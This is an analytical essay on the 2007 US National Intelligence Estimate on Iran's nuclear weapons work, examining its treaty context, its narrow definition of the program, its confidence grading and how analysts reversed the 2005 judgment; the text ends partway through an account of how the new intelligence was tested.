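# The 2007 US Intelligence Estimate on Iran's Nuclear Weapons Work as a Graded Judgment of Compliance

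## The estimate, the treaty and the dispute behind it

In November 2007 US intelligence agencies finished a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative form of joint written judgment, titled "Iran: Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities". On 3 December the government published the key judgments, a short summary, and kept the rest classified. In the first sentence the agencies judged "with high confidence that in fall 2003, Tehran halted its nuclear weapons program".

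Two years earlier the same agencies had judged, also with high confidence, that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. President George W. Bush's administration had since been pressing other governments to punish Iran for its nuclear activities, and some members of Congress feared that the administration was preparing for war. Bush later called the sentence "eye-popping". Treverton (2013) wrote in *CIA Support to Policymakers*, a case study for the agency's history center, that the opening clause seemed to undercut both the argument for military action and the campaign for sanctions.

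A footnote narrowed the sentence a good deal by defining "nuclear weapons program" as the design of a weapon and any secret work on uranium. The definition left out the uranium plants that Iran had declared to inspectors, which were what the sanctions were mainly about. So Iran could have stopped its weapons program, in the footnote's sense, and still be doing what worried other governments most.

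### Fissile material and weaponization

A state that wants a nuclear weapon needs fissile material, meaning highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and a device that makes the material explode. Specialists call the work of designing and building the device weaponization.

Less than one percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that a reactor or a bomb depends on. To raise that share, a conversion plant turns uranium ore concentrate into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and centrifuges spin the gas at high speed to partly separate the heavier and lighter isotopes. One centrifuge achieves very little, so engineers link many into cascades. Low-enriched uranium can fuel a power station, and further enrichment in the same kind of machine yields highly enriched uranium for a weapon. Plutonium, which can also be used in a weapon, forms in reactor fuel, and chemists must then separate it from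 the spent fuel, a step called reprocessing. A reactor moderated by heavy water, like the one Iran planned at Arak, produces plutonium well suited to weapons.

Weaponization does not need these large plants until the end. It includes tests with high explosives, calculations of how neutrons travel through a compressed core, and work on a neutron source to start the reaction.

Producing the fissile material is usually the slowest step in building a nuclear weapon. In *Understanding the NIE*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, Squassoni (2007) wrote that proliferation analysts usually assume weaponization takes six months or less once a state has the material. Thomas Fingar, who chaired the council that produced the estimate, called the production of highly enriched uranium "the pacing element" in Iran's program. If that is right, a state can stop weaponization work, keep enriching, and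 lose relatively little time. The six-month figure is a rule of thumb, and a state with no earlier design work might well need longer, but the intelligence analysts judged that Iran had done such work until 2003. Treverton faulted the key judgments for not stating that fissile material would set the pace.

Weapon design is harder to detect than enrichment. Centrifuge halls are large, and inspectors can pick up uranium particles on a cloth, while few people need to know about a design effort. Squassoni noted that evidence of weaponization can confirm a weapons program, but is so hard to get that analysts do not treat its absence as a gap in their intelligence. She also distinguished capabilities from intentions. Japan has the ingredients of a bomb but does not intend to build one, while Libya intended to build one but made no progress until the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan helped it. Intentions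 are much harder to learn about than capabilities, since only a tiny circle knows the plan in a secret program.

### What Iran had promised

Iran ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970. Three articles matter here in the official text, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA.

Under Article II, a state without nuclear weapons undertakes not to receive them from anyone, not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them, and not to seek or receive help in manufacturing them. The treaty does not define "manufacture", which leaves room to argue whether a design study or an explosives test already counts.

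Article III requires the same state to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programs. Iran's safeguards agreement, concluded in 1974, required it to report its nuclear material and how it used that material, declare the facilities that handled it, and let inspectors check the declarations.

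Article IV preserves an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, provided a state meets the treaty's other duties. The treaty does not list enrichment as a forbidden activity, so a state that declares its centrifuges and keeps honest accounts may run them, even though they bring it close to a weapon. Iran relied on this right throughout the dispute. Britain, France and Germany did not deny that Iran could have civil nuclear power, but Langenbach recounted in an issue brief that they wanted "objective guarantees" against military misuse and urged Iran to give up enrichment altogether.

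The duties also differ in who can rule on a breach. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2025), a legal overview for members of Congress, found that the treaty has no mechanism for determining a violation, and called it "unclear" whether Iran had violated the treaty. Iran's safeguards failures appear to breach Article III, and the IAEA's Board of Governors can find a state in non-compliance with its safeguards obligations and report it to the UN Security Council. Evidence of weapons work may point to a breach of Article II, but no body has the job of ruling on that.

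The inspectors' powers are tied to nuclear material. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's director general, told an interviewer in 2005 that his agency had no "all-encompassing mandate to look for every computer study on weaponization". A year later he reported to the Board that the agency's authority to pursue weapons work was limited without some link to nuclear material. Weaponization, the main subject of the estimate's first sentence, was therefore the activity international inspectors were least able to check, so national intelligence agencies had to fill the gap.

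### From Natanz to sanctions, 2002 to 2007

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed two undisclosed sites at a press conference: an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water facility at Arak. The Congressional Research Service cited former officials who said the United States already knew of at least some of this. Building the sites in secret was not clearly a breach, because Iran's arrangements with the IAEA then required it to provide design information only 180 days before nuclear material entered a new plant. Inspectors discovered the breaches when they started asking what Iran had done with its uranium.

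In one episode, 1.9 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride that Iran had imported in 1991 went missing. Iranian officials first blamed leaking valves on the cylinders. Inspectors then took samples at a Tehran workshop, the Kalaye Electric Company, and found particles of enriched uranium that did not match any material Iran had declared. In October 2003 Iran admitted that it had used the missing gas to test centrifuges there, but it blamed the particles on contaminated parts from abroad.

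ElBaradei reported to the Board in June, August and November 2003. On 12 September, the Board called on Iran to suspend enrichment and gave it until the end of October to remedy its failures. On 21 October, the foreign ministers of Britain, France and Germany reached a deal with Iran in Tehran. Iran agreed to suspend enrichment and reprocessing, cooperate fully with the IAEA, and sign an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, including to undeclared sites. In return, the Europeans affirmed Iran's right to civil nuclear power. The suspension took effect on 10 November, and Iran signed the protocol in December but never ratified it.

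ElBaradei's November report, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), recorded Iran's admission that it had worked on centrifuges for 18 years and on laser enrichment for 12, and had separated a small amount of plutonium. Much of this activity had gone unreported. ElBaradei wrote that Iran had followed a policy of concealment until the month before. He also wrote that there was "no evidence" to date that the undeclared material and activities were related to a weapons program, but that the IAEA would need time to conclude that Iran's nuclear program was exclusively peaceful.

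In 2007 the American analysts judged with high confidence that Iranian military entities had been working to develop nuclear weapons, under government direction, until autumn 2003. This does not strictly contradict ElBaradei, who was reporting on nuclear material and related activities and had little authority to look further. Still, there were hints of weapons work. Goodman and Bowen (2008), in *Behind Iran's nuclear weapons "halt"*, pointed out that in September 2003 the inspectors learned of past experiments in which Iranian scientists had irradiated bismuth. This produces polonium-210, which can be used in a power source for spacecraft or in the neutron initiator of a bomb. Most of the workshops that made Iran's centrifuge parts also belonged to military industrial organizations.

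Iran therefore stopped two different activities in autumn 2003. It announced that it was suspending declared enrichment, and inspectors could verify the suspension. It could not announce the halt to secret weapons work without admitting to that work, which it has always denied doing.

The public suspension ended first. Iran and the Europeans agreed a more detailed version in November 2004, but Iran resumed converting uranium in August 2005, under its new president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad. On 24 September the Board voted by 22 to 1, with 12 abstentions, to find Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. Unlike the American estimate, the resolution, IAEA (2005), attaches no confidence level to its finding. The governors could be categorical because they confined the finding to what inspectors had documented, namely the reporting failures that ElBaradei had set out two years before,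 most of which nobody seriously disputed. On Iran's intentions, the Board said only that it was "uncertain of Iran's motives" for the concealment. It also recorded that the suspension was voluntary and not legally binding, so Iran had broken no rule by resuming its work, though it had damaged confidence.

In January 2006 Iran announced that it would restart centrifuge research at Natanz. On 4 February the IAEA Board reported the case to the Security Council, and two days later Iran said it would stop applying the Additional Protocol. In July the Council adopted Resolution 1696, which made Iran's previously voluntary suspension of enrichment legally binding. Resolution 1737, in December, imposed the first sanctions and extended the suspension to heavy-water projects. Resolution 1747 added to the sanctions in March 2007, but Iran kept installing centrifuges.

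By December 2007, Iran was openly defying a binding demand to stop enriching uranium. The estimate's first sentence concerned a separate matter, on which the evidence was almost entirely secret. A reader who took "nuclear weapons program" in its everyday sense could easily have thought the dispute was over.

### Who writes an estimate, and why Iraq mattered

Best (2010), in *Intelligence Estimates*, a guide for Congress, described how the agencies produce an estimate. The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts and outside experts under the director of national intelligence, circulates terms of reference that set the main questions. One or more analysts write a draft. Agency representatives then review it line by line and record how much confidence they have in each key judgment. The agency heads, chaired by the director, approve the final text, which goes to the president,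 senior officials and the intelligence committees of Congress. An agency that disagrees can have its view printed alongside the main one.

An estimate therefore has more institutional authority than any single agency's paper, which is partly why the administration had such difficulty dismissing the Iran finding. But its analysis is not necessarily better. Best quoted a 2004 internal review in which former senior intelligence officials said that estimates rarely contain new analysis and mostly compile earlier judgments. Others have complained that negotiation among agencies weakens the judgments. Estimates ought to be most useful on secret programs, because outsiders know little about them, but for the same reason hardly any outsiders can check the result.

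The agencies' worst recent failure had been of this kind. In an October 2002 estimate, they judged that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding a nuclear program. The White House released a public paper based on the estimate, which became central to the congressional debate about going to war. The invading forces found no such weapons. A presidential commission later judged the agencies "dead wrong in almost all" of their conclusions about Iraq's weapons.

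Squassoni argued that the analysts of 2002 had assumed Iraq's intentions and then interpreted its capabilities to match. In 2007 the analysts stated at the outset of the Iran estimate that they did not assume Iran wanted nuclear weapons. She also noted that the public summary of the Iraq estimate lacked many of the classified version's caveats, so Congress and the public saw a firmer case than the analysts had made. The agencies responded to the Iraq failure with stricter rules on sources and wording, and the Iran estimate was the most prominent product of those rules. Bush later wondered whether the agencies had been so anxious not to repeat the mistake that they had now underestimated a threat.

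Congress also had Iraq in mind. In June 2006 Harry Reid, the Senate minority leader and a Democrat, introduced a bill to require a new estimate on Iran. In *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions*, Reid (2006) complained that much of the administration's earlier talk of "mushroom clouds, yellow cake, and aluminum tubes" was exaggerated or based on suspect intelligence. His bill would have required the director of national intelligence to state the confidence level of the key judgments, the quality of the sources and the extent of any gaps. The demand for a graded finding therefore came partly from politicians who had voted on Iraq without seeing how the intelligence was graded.

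Later that year Congress wrote the requirement into section 1213 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2007. The act called for a comprehensive classified estimate on Iran and said the director "should" also submit an unclassified summary of the key judgments, as far as protecting sources allowed. The National Intelligence Council had its own reasons to start work, because some of the information behind its existing assessment was several years old and Iran's enrichment was advancing. It split the subject into three estimates to keep the task manageable. The nuclear estimate was due early in 2007 but did not reach Congress until Saturday, 1 December.

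## What the estimate judged and how firmly

The public part of the estimate has a few pages of explanation, followed by eight key judgments, lettered A to H, and a table comparing some of them with the agencies' 2005 assessment. Twelve years later, in *2007 Iran Nuclear NIE*, Fingar wrote that the published judgments filled three of the estimate's 140 pages and that most critics and defenders had little else to base their views on. Kerr (2007) said on the day of the release, in *Statement by the Principal Deputy Director of National Intelligence*, that the published judgments were consistent with the full estimate. Outsiders have had to take that on trust, so the exact wording of those three pages matters.

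According to the scope note, the analysts used intelligence reporting available up to 31 October 2007 and looked ten years ahead, a horizon they thought better suited to capabilities than to intentions. They assumed that the goals of Iran's leaders and the country's form of government would stay roughly as they had been since Ayatollah Khomeini's death in 1989, and admitted that they could not confidently predict a change. They did not assess how Iran might behave in negotiations.

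### The judgments, sorted by question

The estimate's lettering is little help to a reader who wants to know whether Iran was keeping its promises. Judgment A by itself covers the halt, its cause, the work before it, the chance of a restart and whether Iran already had a bomb. The table below rearranges the judgments by the question each one answers.

| Question | What the analysts judged | Grade | Judgment |
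|---|---|---|---|
| Had Iran worked on nuclear weapons? | Yes, military entities did so under government direction until fall 2003 | High | A |
| Did it stop? | Yes, in fall 2003, for at least several years | High | A |
| Did the whole program stop? | Yes | Only moderate for the Energy Department and the National Intelligence Council; no separate grade from the others | A |
| Had it restarted by mid-2007? | No | Moderate | A |
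| Was Iran keeping the option open? | Yes, at a minimum | Moderate-to-high | A |
| Did it intend to develop weapons in 2007? | "We do not know" | None | A |
| Would it maintain the halt? | Not enough intelligence to judge confidently | None | E |
| Did it already have a weapon? | No | Moderate-to-high | A |
| Had it imported bomb material? | Probably some | Low | B |
| Had it obtained enough for a weapon? | No | Moderate-to-high | B |
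| When could it make enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon? | Probably between 2010 and 2015; late 2009 at the earliest, but very unlikely | Moderate; the State Department's intelligence bureau thought it unlikely before 2013 | C |
| Where would it make that uranium? | Probably at covert sites | Moderate | F |
| When could it have enough plutonium? | Not before about 2015 | High | G |
| Could it build a weapon eventually? | Yes, if it decided to | High | H |

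The analysts graded statements of fact. They made no legal findings and nowhere wrote that Iran had violated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so readers have to apply the treaty to those facts themselves. The judgment on Iran's past work comes closest to a finding of breach, since a military effort to develop nuclear weapons is hard to reconcile with a promise not to manufacture them. It is also one of the firmest judgments in the document. Stephen Hadley, Bush's national security adviser, put it first when he summarized the estimate at a White House (2007) briefing on the day of the release. In the key judgments it is the first bullet under A, below the judgment that Iran had halted the work.

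The agencies were less confident about questions closer to the present, although policymakers mostly needed to know about the present and the future. The agencies had high confidence about what Iran did before autumn 2003 and about a halt of "at least several years". They had moderate confidence about mid-2007 and gave no grade for Iran's intentions at the time of writing.

Nobody disputed in December 2007 that Iran was breaching the Security Council's order to stop enrichment, so this breach needed no grade. The analysts presented it in the key judgments only as an example, under judgment D, of work that could be applied to weapons. They noted that the civilian enrichment program was continuing but did not add that the Council had ordered Iran to stop it. Under D they also judged, with high confidence, that since fall 2003 Iran had carried on research with commercial and conventional military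 uses, some of which would be "of limited use for nuclear weapons". They evidently did not count this research as part of the halted program, and they did not publish where they drew the line.

A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2007), published the day after the release, noted another gap, which is that the treaty requires Iran's nuclear program to be solely peaceful and the agencies expressed no confidence that it was. Their finding that Iran had stopped designing a weapon falls well short of showing this, especially since they also thought Iran was keeping the option open.

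### What counted as the "nuclear weapons program"

The estimate's footnote defines the nuclear weapons program as weapon design and weaponization, plus covert work related to uranium conversion and enrichment. It excludes Iran's declared uranium plants.

The estimate therefore counts uranium work as part of the weapons program only if it is secret, so a centrifuge in a hall open to inspectors is excluded even if it is identical to one at a hidden site. One reason to draw the line there is that inspectors who visit a declared plant have a fair chance of noticing if Iran diverts its uranium. Under judgment F, the analysts also assessed that Iran would probably use covert facilities to make uranium for a bomb. But Goodman and Bowen objected that this distinction glossed over enrichment's dual use, because Iran was perfecting the process in its declared plant whatever the plant was for. They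 also preferred "suspension" to "halt", which they thought too concrete given how uncertain the rest of the summary was.

The definition also does not mention plutonium, so a reader cannot tell whether secret reprocessing work would have counted. It leaves out missiles too. In February 2008 Mike McConnell, the director of national intelligence, divided a nuclear weapons capability into three parts in his threat assessment to the Senate, ODNI (2008): producing fissile material, delivering a weapon, and designing and weaponizing the warhead. He reported that Iran had halted the last of these, along with covert military uranium work, and that enrichment and missile development continued. In his sentence on the halt he named the activities and dropped the phrase "nuclear weapons program". According to The New York Sun's *U.S. Spy Chief Retreats on Iran Estimate*, he told senators that he would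 have described the program by its component parts, of which the halted portion was "maybe the least significant".

Treverton thought the agencies should have opened the scope note with a prominent warning that the estimate was not about Iran's civil program. Instead they described it as an assessment of Iran's "nuclear intentions and capabilities", which a reader would naturally take to include the civil program.

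The footnote also makes two of the estimate's judgments hard to reconcile. It includes covert uranium conversion and enrichment in the program, which the analysts judged with high confidence in the first sentence to have been halted. Under F, however, they wrote only that the covert uranium efforts "probably were halted" and "probably had not been restarted" by mid-2007. A whole program cannot be more likely to have stopped than any one of its parts, so if "probably" was the right word for the uranium work, no stronger word was justified for the program as the footnote defines it. Perhaps the analysts had mainly weapon design in mind when they wrote the first sentence. McConnell's February statement suggests otherwise, since he explicitly extended high confidence to the covert uranium work, though he narrowed it to "military" work.

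The Energy Department, which runs the American weapons laboratories, and the National Intelligence Council, which produced the estimate, dissented on a related point. They accepted that Iran had stopped the nuclear weapons work the agencies knew about, but because of gaps in the intelligence, they were only moderately confident that it had stopped all such work. The council was therefore less confident in the estimate's main judgment than some of the agencies that approved it.

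The analysts put this dissent in parentheses, in the second bullet under A. In the comparison table at the end, they left out the explanation about intelligence gaps and the word "only", so the two bodies "have moderate confidence". Someone who read only the table could mistake the dissent for an endorsement.

### The published scale

A page headed "What We Mean When We Say" precedes the key judgments. Researchers at the National Intelligence University found that estimates in the early 2000s, including the 2002 one on Iraq, increasingly stated confidence levels without clearly defining them. The page in the Iran estimate was meant to fix that. The agencies used it to warn that their judgments "are not facts, proof, or knowledge" and to define likelihood and confidence separately.

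Likelihood is how probable the analysts think a statement is. The page has a seven-step scale: remote, very unlikely, unlikely, even chance, probably or likely, very likely, and almost certainly. The agencies gave no numbers, only the rule that the last three steps mean better than even. Kristan Wheaton, who taught intelligence studies at Mercyhurst University, examined the page in *Page Five In Detail* (2008), part of a series on his blog, Sources and Methods. He noted that earlier versions had five steps, so each would cover about 20 percentage points if the steps were equal, compared with about 14 in the Iran version. In earlier versions the agencies had also explained that precise numbers "would imply more rigor than we intended". Wheaton thought they probably dropped that sentence from the Iran estimate to save space.

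Two other groups of words fall outside the scale. Analysts use "might" and "may" when they cannot assess likelihood, usually because information is missing or fragmentary. They use "we cannot rule out" for an improbable event that would be serious enough to mention. In judgment B, for instance, they could not rule out that Iran had already acquired a weapon from abroad.

Confidence describes how well supported a judgment is. Moderate confidence generally means the information is credible and plausible, but not good enough or well enough corroborated for a higher grade. Low confidence generally means the information is doubtful or too fragmentary for solid inferences, or that analysts have serious concerns about the sources.

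Wheaton illustrated the difference with two analysts who both judge an event likely. One is a novice working against a deadline who does not know the sources well, and the other is a veteran who has had time to check everything. Another week of research could change the novice's estimate a lot, but probably not the veteran's. A complete judgment would state both likelihood and confidence, for example that an event is likely and that the analysts have high confidence in that assessment.

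The definition of high confidence is looser than it appears. It generally means that the judgment rests on high-quality information "and/or" that the nature of the issue makes a solid judgment possible. Judgment H, that Iran had the scientific and industrial capacity to build a weapon eventually, could be rated high confidence on the second ground, since a country's industrial capacity is hard to hide. Weapon design is so hard to observe that the high-confidence judgment on the halt very probably rested on unusually good information. Readers have to infer this, because the label "high confidence" covers both cases.

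Unlike the definition of high confidence, the definitions of moderate and low confidence mention only information and sources, not the nature of the issue. On a strict reading, a judgment about an easy question with poor sources could qualify as both high and low confidence. Wheaton thought the agencies should also have listed other things that affect how much an analyst's judgment is worth, such as expertise, time and method, and called the omission disingenuous.

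### Where the wording departs from the scale

The analysts often did not follow their own explanatory page. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012) compared this estimate with 379 declassified ones and counted 19 uses of "confidence" in its key judgments. Eight were high, three moderate-to-high, seven moderate and one low. They argued that nearly all of these uses express a likelihood instead of qualifying one. They asked whether "moderate confidence" that Iran had not restarted its program meant that the chance of an active program was closer to 20 percent or 60 percent, which the published text does not make clear.

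The analysts gave both a likelihood and a confidence level for some judgments under B, C and F, contrary to the claim that they never did so. For example, they judged with moderate confidence that Iran "probably" would be able to make enough highly enriched uranium between 2010 and 2015. But the graded judgments about the halt under A, which mattered most for compliance, have no likelihood word attached, apart from a later remark about the halt's cause.

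Judgment G has the same defect. The analysts had high confidence that Iran "will not be technically capable" of making enough plutonium before about 2015. Wheaton, in *Looking at the Fine Print*, objected that this phrasing treats a future event as certain. He considered several meanings of "confidence". It might describe how sure the analysts felt, which psychologists know is a poor guide to accuracy. It might be a synonym for likelihood, but the agencies had defined likelihood separately. Or it might work like a pollster's margin of error, but a margin must apply to a number or at least a likelihood word, and this judgment has neither. He concluded that he did not know what the agencies meant, and feared that they might not know either.

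Wheaton also cited a thesis by a Mercyhurst student, Mike Lyden, who compared forty years of estimates with what had happened. Statements with likelihood words were about 75 percent accurate, and statements worded as certain were about 50 percent accurate. This is a secondhand report of an unpublished thesis, and statements with likelihood words are easier to count as accurate than flat assertions, so the gap may overstate the benefit of hedging. But it gives some reason to be wary of the flat phrasing.

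The estimate judged with "moderate-to-high" confidence that Iran was keeping open the option to develop nuclear weapons, that it did not have one, and that it had not obtained enough material to make one. The page of definitions does not include that confidence level. The phrase might mean a level between moderate and high, or it might mean that some agencies had moderate confidence and others high, since each agency's representatives assign their own levels. A policymaker would want to know which, because a disagreement among agencies would raise questions that a shared intermediate view would not.

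In judgment B, the analysts assessed "with low confidence that Iran probably has imported" some weapons-usable material. Lewis (2008), in *Estimative Language, Then and Now*, a post on the blog Arms Control Wonk, asked how evidence that deserves little confidence could make something probable and not merely plausible. He suspected that such phrases mostly give officials permission to disregard an estimate. He also doubted that confidence levels were independent of likelihood words, which had barely changed from those in a chart he had seen in a 1974 defense intelligence estimate on China.

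Under the agencies' definitions, an analyst can say "probably" with low confidence without contradiction. Like Wheaton's novice, the analyst can think something more likely than not and know that the opinion rests on very little. But the agencies reserved "might" and "may" for cases in which information is too sketchy or fragmented to assess the likelihood, and their definition of low confidence also covers information that is too fragmented for solid inferences. If that was the problem with the reports of imports, the agencies should have written "Iran might have imported" under their own rules, but "probably" could stand if they doubted a source. The public cannot tell whether the problem was fragmented information or a doubtful source.

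The least defensible inconsistency concerns the cause of the halt. In the second sentence of A, the analysts had high confidence that Iran had acted "primarily in response to increasing international scrutiny and pressure". In the last bullet under A, they assessed that Iran "probably" halted for that reason. Under E they repeated the point with neither a grade nor a likelihood word. They inferred from it that Iran weighed costs and benefits and was not rushing to a weapon regardless of the costs, so the right mix of threats and opportunities "might" persuade it to extend the halt.

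That chain mattered because it was the analysts' main guidance on what to do about Iran. High confidence and "probably" can coexist if the analysts were very sure that pressure was more likely than not the cause. But a reader who saw only the second sentence would come away with a much firmer view of the cause. Squassoni also noted that Iran had since reversed both steps that had shown it was open to pressure, the enrichment suspension and the Additional Protocol, and asked what the analysts would conclude from the reversal. They had recorded the return to enrichment under C but had not addressed it where they discussed Iran's openness to influence.

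Wheaton's *Confidence Is Not the Only Issue* (Sources and Methods, 2008) found a defined likelihood word in about 29 percent of the sentences in the key judgments, much as in other recent estimates. The Iran estimate improved on some of those by using no likelihood words from outside the published list. Wheaton was still concerned about "probably", which made up 73 percent of the approved likelihood words used across six recent public estimates. He suggested that it might be a safe choice for analysts who believed something stronger, or the one word that all sixteen agencies could accept.

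### Putting the grades together

A president reading the key judgments in December 2007 would have wanted to know whether Iran then had a secret nuclear weapons program. The closest answer was the judgment, made with moderate confidence, that Iran had not restarted its program by mid-2007. That judgment depended on others, including the judgment that the program had stopped. The agencies warned on their page of definitions that "some assessments are built on previous judgments", but they did not show how doubts accumulate when that happens.

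An example with invented numbers makes the effect visible. Suppose there is a 0.9 probability that Iran halted the work the agencies knew about. Suppose that, if it did, there is a 0.75 probability that this was the whole program, with nothing else running out of sight. And suppose that, if both of those hold, there is a 0.75 probability that Iran had not restarted by mid-2007. The probability that all three hold is the product:

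0.9 × 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.51

Each statement looks fairly safe on its own, but together they give a probability of only about 0.51 that Iran had no program in 2007. The other 0.49 covers three cases: the known work never stopped (0.10), the known work stopped but there was other work the agencies had not seen (about 0.23), or all work stopped and some later restarted (about 0.17). The 0.51 is slightly too low as an answer to the president's question, because unseen work might also have ended by 2007.

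The agencies published no such numbers, so 0.51 should not be read as their view. Other guesses give very different results. If the known work is given 0.95 and each of the other two steps 0.6, the product is 0.34. If each of those two steps is given 0.85 instead, it is 0.69. A reader cannot choose among these guesses from the published scale.

Confidence grades are not probabilities, so they cannot be multiplied. Analysts with moderate confidence in a statement might think it almost certainly true but want a second source, or they might think it only slightly more likely than not. It is also unclear what the moderate grade for "not restarted" covers. If the agencies meant it as their overall verdict on mid-2007, it already includes their doubts about the halt, and multiplying would count those doubts twice. If they assumed the halt had happened and meant only that they had seen no sign of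 a restart, the chance that Iran had a weapons program in 2007 was higher than the grade suggests.

In February, two months after the estimate, McConnell repeated the moderate-confidence judgment for mid-2007 but added that, since Iran had tried to hide these activities, "we do not know if these activities have been restarted". The estimate had used "we do not know" about Iran's intentions, but McConnell applied it to the activity itself, which left the matter even less settled.

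### What changed from 2005

The estimate includes a three-row table comparing its judgments with those of the May 2005 assessment. The first row shows the best-known change. In 2005 the agencies had high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons despite its treaty obligations and foreign pressure, though they did not consider it immovable. By 2007 they instead had high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons work.

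The older statement concerns Iran's determination, and the newer one concerns what it was doing. A government can be determined to have a weapon and still pause work on one, so both judgments could be true. The agencies had been highly confident that Iran was determined to develop weapons. They now said they did not know whether it intended to, and added, more mildly, that the halt "suggests" it was less determined than they had thought.

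The reversal is sharper on the effect of pressure. In 2005 the agencies judged that Iran was pressing on despite it. If the 2007 judgment was right, Iran had given way to pressure about a year and a half before the 2005 assessment. Squassoni asked whether the 2005 analysts had assumed a crash program, since the 2007 analysts rejected the idea of "a rush to a weapon".

The other two rows concern dates, which the agencies revised much less. In 2005 they had moderate confidence that Iran was unlikely to make a weapon before the early to mid-2010s. They added that it could have enough fissile material by the end of the 2000s if it made faster progress than they had seen. In 2007 they judged that Iran would probably be able to produce enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon sometime between 2010 and 2015. They gave late 2009 as the earliest possible date but called it very unlikely.

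The rows do not quite match because the 2005 judgment was about making a weapon, while the 2007 one was about making the material for it and gave no date for the weapon itself. Even so, Goodman and Bowen concluded that the core assessment of capability had hardly moved. They noted that American agencies had been placing an Iranian bomb five to ten years away since the mid-1990s, which one observer called a "rolling estimate". The halt made little difference to the date because enrichment, the slow step, had not stopped.

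## How the analysts reached the judgment

Until the summer of 2007, the analysts were on course to repeat the 2005 assessment. They changed their minds about the weapons program in the last five months of drafting, after new intelligence arrived. They spent much of that time checking whether Iran had planted the intelligence. Nearly everything the public knows about this work comes from people who did it, supervised it or received the results. Their accounts agree on the outline but differ on some details.

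### The June draft

Treverton dates the decision to write the estimate to late 2006. The Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates*, a background guide, gives the total time as seventeen months, which implies a start in mid-2006. The seventeen months may be counted from the first requests in Congress. Vann Van Diepen, the national intelligence officer for weapons of mass destruction, led the work. Goodman and Bowen reported that the official who coordinated intelligence on Iran across the agencies also contributed. Agency representatives reviewed the text in several rounds, each lasting several days.

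Early in June 2007, Fingar received the next-to-last draft. He later wrote that its judgments were essentially those of 2005, stated somewhat more clearly. The only remaining step was approval by the agency heads, who meet for this purpose as the National Intelligence Board.

According to a post on Arms Control Wonk (2007), the 2005 text was itself only a "memo to holders", which updates an existing estimate with new information and leaves the rest unchanged. The analysts were therefore about to reconfirm an update rather than a full reassessment. Fingar told the journalist Gareth Porter that earlier estimates "damn near came to be sacred texts" and that analysts did not go back to the original information.

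The 2005 assessment relied heavily on a laptop computer that had reached the CIA through German intelligence in 2004. It held thousands of pages of drawings and data on an apparent effort, Project 1-11, to fit a nuclear payload to Iran's Shahab-3 missile. Baker and Linzer (2007) reported in the Washington Post article *Diving Deep, Unearthing a Surprise* that the agencies had learned nothing new about the project for three years and that the laptop contained no drawings made after February 2003. Robert Walpole, who had led work on an estimate of Iran's program in 2001, pointed out to Fingar that evidence of weaponization had stopped coming in. At a dinner in Tehran in 2005, two senior Iranian politicians, Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani and Hassan Rouhani, had told visiting American experts that Iran had stopped its weapons research because the ability to enrich uranium was enough.

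None of this proved that Iran had stopped. The agencies might have lost access to a program that was still running, and Iranian politicians had an obvious interest in saying it was over. Still, three years without new evidence should have made analysts less sure of a judgment about what Iran was doing at the time, but they apparently left it unchanged. The draft did provoke sharp debate. "The less data you have, the more you argue," one person familiar with the discussions told Baker and Linzer.

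A rival explanation for the estimate's delay is that disagreement among analysts held it up. About three weeks before the release, Common Dreams (2007) carried a news agency report in which unnamed sources said that Vice President Dick Cheney had pressed analysts to drop dissenting views. In the same report, a former CIA officer said that the estimate had been ready a year earlier, but the director of national intelligence had held it back because he wanted a consensus. That claim is hard to reconcile with a decision in late 2006 to start writing the estimate. But the two explanations could both account for part of the delay, and the agencies certainly did disagree.

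### The new intelligence

Fingar has said a fair amount publicly about the kind of information that arrived, but almost nothing about its content. He wrote that a years-long collection effort began to produce "significant new streams of information" in the first half of 2007, and that the analysts did not know at first what they had because nobody had yet evaluated it. In a 2008 interview with Greg Bruno for the Council on Foreign Relations, he said the information came from more than one source and concerned a wide range of nuclear activities and intentions as well as weaponization.

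Unnamed officials told Baker and Linzer that after the June debate Hayden, the CIA director, and Keith Alexander, the head of the National Security Agency, directed large resources at Iranians who might have worked on the warhead. They said this effort produced intercepts of Iranian officials talking among themselves, including an officer named in the laptop's files. According to two of the sources, the speakers complained about the closure of the weapons program four years before and disagreed about whether work would ever resume. Porter also cites a Los Angeles Times report that some of the information came from the "journal or diary" of an Iranian who had helped manage the military program.

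If these reports are right, the analysts had good reason to take the material seriously. Private complaints about a decision are better evidence of it than a politician's remarks to foreign guests, and the officer's name connected the conversations to the older documents. But the public has only a paraphrase of the conversations from officials who had already decided what they meant, so it cannot tell whether the Iranians themselves mentioned nuclear weapons.

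The accounts also differ on timing. Fingar says the new streams began before the June draft was finished, while Baker and Linzer describe a push that came after it. Probably some material was already waiting for evaluation, and the later effort added the most important part.

On 11 July Fingar testified to the House Armed Services Committee that Iran was "determined to develop nuclear weapons", repeating the 2005 judgment word for word. That was still the agencies' official position, and he could hardly have replaced it with information that nobody had finished checking. Even so, the agencies reversed the judgment less than five months after their chief analyst had restated it to Congress. Fingar told Bruno he had no problem calling the change an about-face.

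### Testing it

The analysts stopped the approval process and started again from the evidence, weighing the new and old reports against each other. Intelligence officials told Baker and Linzer that the analysts went through more than 1,000 pieces of evidence repeatedly. By September their draft was radically different from the one in June.

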